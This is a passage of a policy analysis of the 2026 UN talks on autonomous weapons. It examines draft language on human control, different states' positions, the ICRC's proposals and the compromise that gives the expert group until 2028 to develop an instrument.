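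Even a mandatory list would have left commanders much freedom. The ICRC pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or time, so a commander could limit a munition to nine hours and comply. The draft had also dropped a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may make. The ICRC, Norway and Nigeria asked to restore it, while Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway thought such a limit would be practical, because the weapon would need new authorisation once it reached the number. If the drone could attack only one truck per authorisation, somebody would have a chance to notice that the first "gun" was a bundle of pipes before the drone attacked again.

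Other safeguards disappeared later. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records complaints that the earlier December draft also lacked language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The July draft included such requirements again, and the ICRC urged states to keep them.

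According to in den Bosch, the text still requires that the use of the weapon and its expected effects in different circumstances "can be understood". He had explained on 3 September that the text no longer tried to ensure actual understanding, because this is difficult (United Nations transcript). The requirement is weaker than Bode and Watts's condition that the operator must understand how the system chooses targets, since an engineer may be able to understand a weapon that its operator does not.

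The loss of the phrase "design and development" matters for the theory of procedural norms because Bode and Huelss argue that designers decide much of the human role long before an attack. In den Bosch says the text still covers risks at various stages of a weapon's life, so it may cover some of these design choices indirectly.

Human Rights Watch also objects that the final version refers only to international humanitarian law rather than international law as a whole. This difference may matter less than it seems. In den Bosch describes the standard as international law applicable in armed conflict, and Norway understood similar American wording to include human rights law wherever it applies in war.

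### Does "control and human judgment" create a duty?

Just before adoption, Türkiye put on record that it would join the consensus only on certain understandings, including that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It reads the word "must" in the text as a reminder of obligations that each state already has. It noted that it has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that sets out many of the rules on attacks. It also said that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research and industry or require anyone to share source code. These concerns are understandable, since Turkish companies make weapons such as the Kargu-2.

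The text does not bind any state, so a state that interprets it differently from Türkiye has no treaty obligation to enforce. Türkiye's statement does not bind the other states either.

The ICRC also denies that human control is a new standard, for nearly the opposite reason. It told the group that existing law does not necessarily demand direct control over a weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. They have to be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. If the ICRC is right, civilians lose little from the absence of a new standard, because the old one is already demanding. But if existing law requires only a careful decision before launch, the phrase adds almost nothing to it. The two could sign the same sentence because it leaves open which reading of the law is correct.

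### The positions and their reasons

Russia told the preparatory committee that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It thinks the weapons have great advantages that can reduce harm. It calls human control important, but wants each state to decide the form and methods of that control.

The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, and sought flexibility on human judgement in the September text, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In 2021 its delegation argued that a non-binding document would help clarify what the law requires and promote responsible behaviour. This argument is reasonable if governments write specific guidelines and follow them, but the Pentagon's directive suggests that national guidelines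 may be as vague as the international text.

China's delegate wanted human control to be the core of the main clause and supported restoring the original word order. But China resisted limits on scale, duration and area, and called legal obligations an internal affair on which there could be no uniform standard. It seems more willing than Russia to accept new rules, though perhaps not detailed ones.

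The ICRC wants a binding treaty, and its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions to the text. The first is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously risk unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The second would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A bus carrying troops can be a military objective because of its use, but it may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes.

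These additions would affect practice far more than the argument about word order. A Harpy that attacks military radars might still be lawful, but a drone that picks out lorries by itself would not be, unless the lorries' design made them unmistakably military. The second restriction was removed from earlier drafts, which suggests that some governments also expected it to matter.

Other supporters of a treaty stress accountability and a common standard. Panama argued that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime. Austria warned that many separate national interpretations could undermine the law. In Human Rights Watch's joint appeal, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International called for negotiations "before these systems become entrenched in military practice". Her argument for acting quickly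 is close to the theory that Bode and Huelss propose.

### Two more years

The Review Conference ran from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

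The compromise gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal nature. A binding protocol remains possible. The conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "develop" the instrument instead. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity (Anews). Both descriptions seem fair, because the states had previously asked only for elements of an instrument and now want the instrument itself, but a government that opposes binding rules can still block them in 2028.

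It is less certain who caused the deadlock. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying The Guardian, reports that Russia led the opposition and delayed the talks from the first day, while American delegates hesitated over a binding treaty but looked for a compromise. It lists European and NATO states among those that supported or were open to a new protocol, but also lists Britain, France, Germany and Türkiye among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Some of these states may have been willing to discuss a protocol they did not want.

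Outside the convention, support looks much larger. In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. The ICRC counts 163 states that support this call, though supporting it does not necessarily mean wanting a binding treaty now. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 70 of them parties to the convention. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 such parties in August. Seventy is a majority of the convention's 128 parties, but its decisions require consensus.

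Supporters could therefore write a treaty outside the convention, as other states did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. In den Bosch warned of a breakaway treaty in March, in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Such a treaty could have stricter rules, but Russia and the United States probably wouldn't join. The land mine treaty, also made outside the convention, is a somewhat encouraging precedent, but several European states have recently withdrawn from it because of the threat from Russia.

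Public opinion may not push governments as strongly as campaigners hope. In 2018 Human Rights Watch argued that the public conscience favours human control, but it relied mainly on statements by governments as evidence. In Jungherr and colleagues' nine-country survey, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. This suggests that warnings about danger could increase demand for the weapons as well as for limits on them. It does not refute the campaigners, because people can support military AI and still want a person to approve each strike.

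### Does existing practice set the terms?

If routine practice sets the international standard, we would expect diplomats to tend to protect weapons that armed forces already use. The definition is evidence against a simple version of this claim, because it depends on what a weapon can do and appears to include air defence systems that have been in service for decades.

The clause on human control supports the claim better. Singapore used the example of air defence to argue against requiring people to keep control throughout an operation. Air defence needs that flexibility, but this doesn't explain why the same flexibility should apply to a munition that searches a road for nine hours. States could have written an exception for incoming missiles, as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose, and kept a stricter rule for everything else. A general clause loose enough for the fastest weapons also gives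 the owners of slower weapons freedom they don't need.

The ICRC defended the listed measures by telling delegates that limits on targets, time and area "reflect existing military practice", including with existing autonomous weapons. This was partly meant to persuade reluctant governments that they would have to change little. But it also meant that an organisation seeking strict rules was using current practice as its baseline, which looks like the kind of unexamined endorsement Bode had found earlier in these talks. However, the practices the ICRC endorsed help people keep control, so a standard that develops from practice need not be a bad one.

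Because the definition doesn't address decision-support systems, it gives states no reason to discuss how long an analyst should examine a name on a list, or how many targets one officer may approve in an hour. Existing law still applies, as the UN findings on Minab showed, but an instrument based on this definition would add no further rules for an analyst who has 20 seconds to examine a name.

Some evidence suggests that the debate has changed what governments are willing to say. Russia and the United States objected to references to human control in 2019, but in 2026 both joined a consensus that requires it. In a 2025 note for HCSS, Bode called a sufficient level of human control a recognised principle, and the September text strengthens that claim. Nothing in the diplomatic record shows that any crew now has more time, better information or more freedom to refuse an attack.

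National policy may also have influenced the UN's wording. The Pentagon's directive referred to "appropriate levels of human judgment" in 2012, a year before Article 36 proposed its phrase, and the UN drafts of 2025 combined similar words with "control". The resemblance doesn't prove that anyone copied the directive. If someone did, policy officials would have shaped the wording more directly than weapons crews.

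Ukraine's example suggests that how a state fights does not always determine its diplomatic position. Its heavy use of AI-guided drones gives it an obvious interest in weapons that need less human input. Yet in September its delegate supported the listed measures and opposed removing the description of control, warning that some actors could exploit the omission. In November it was reportedly among the states supporting or open to a new protocol. Ukraine may hope that limits would restrain Russia, or it may want to stay close to the European governments that support it.
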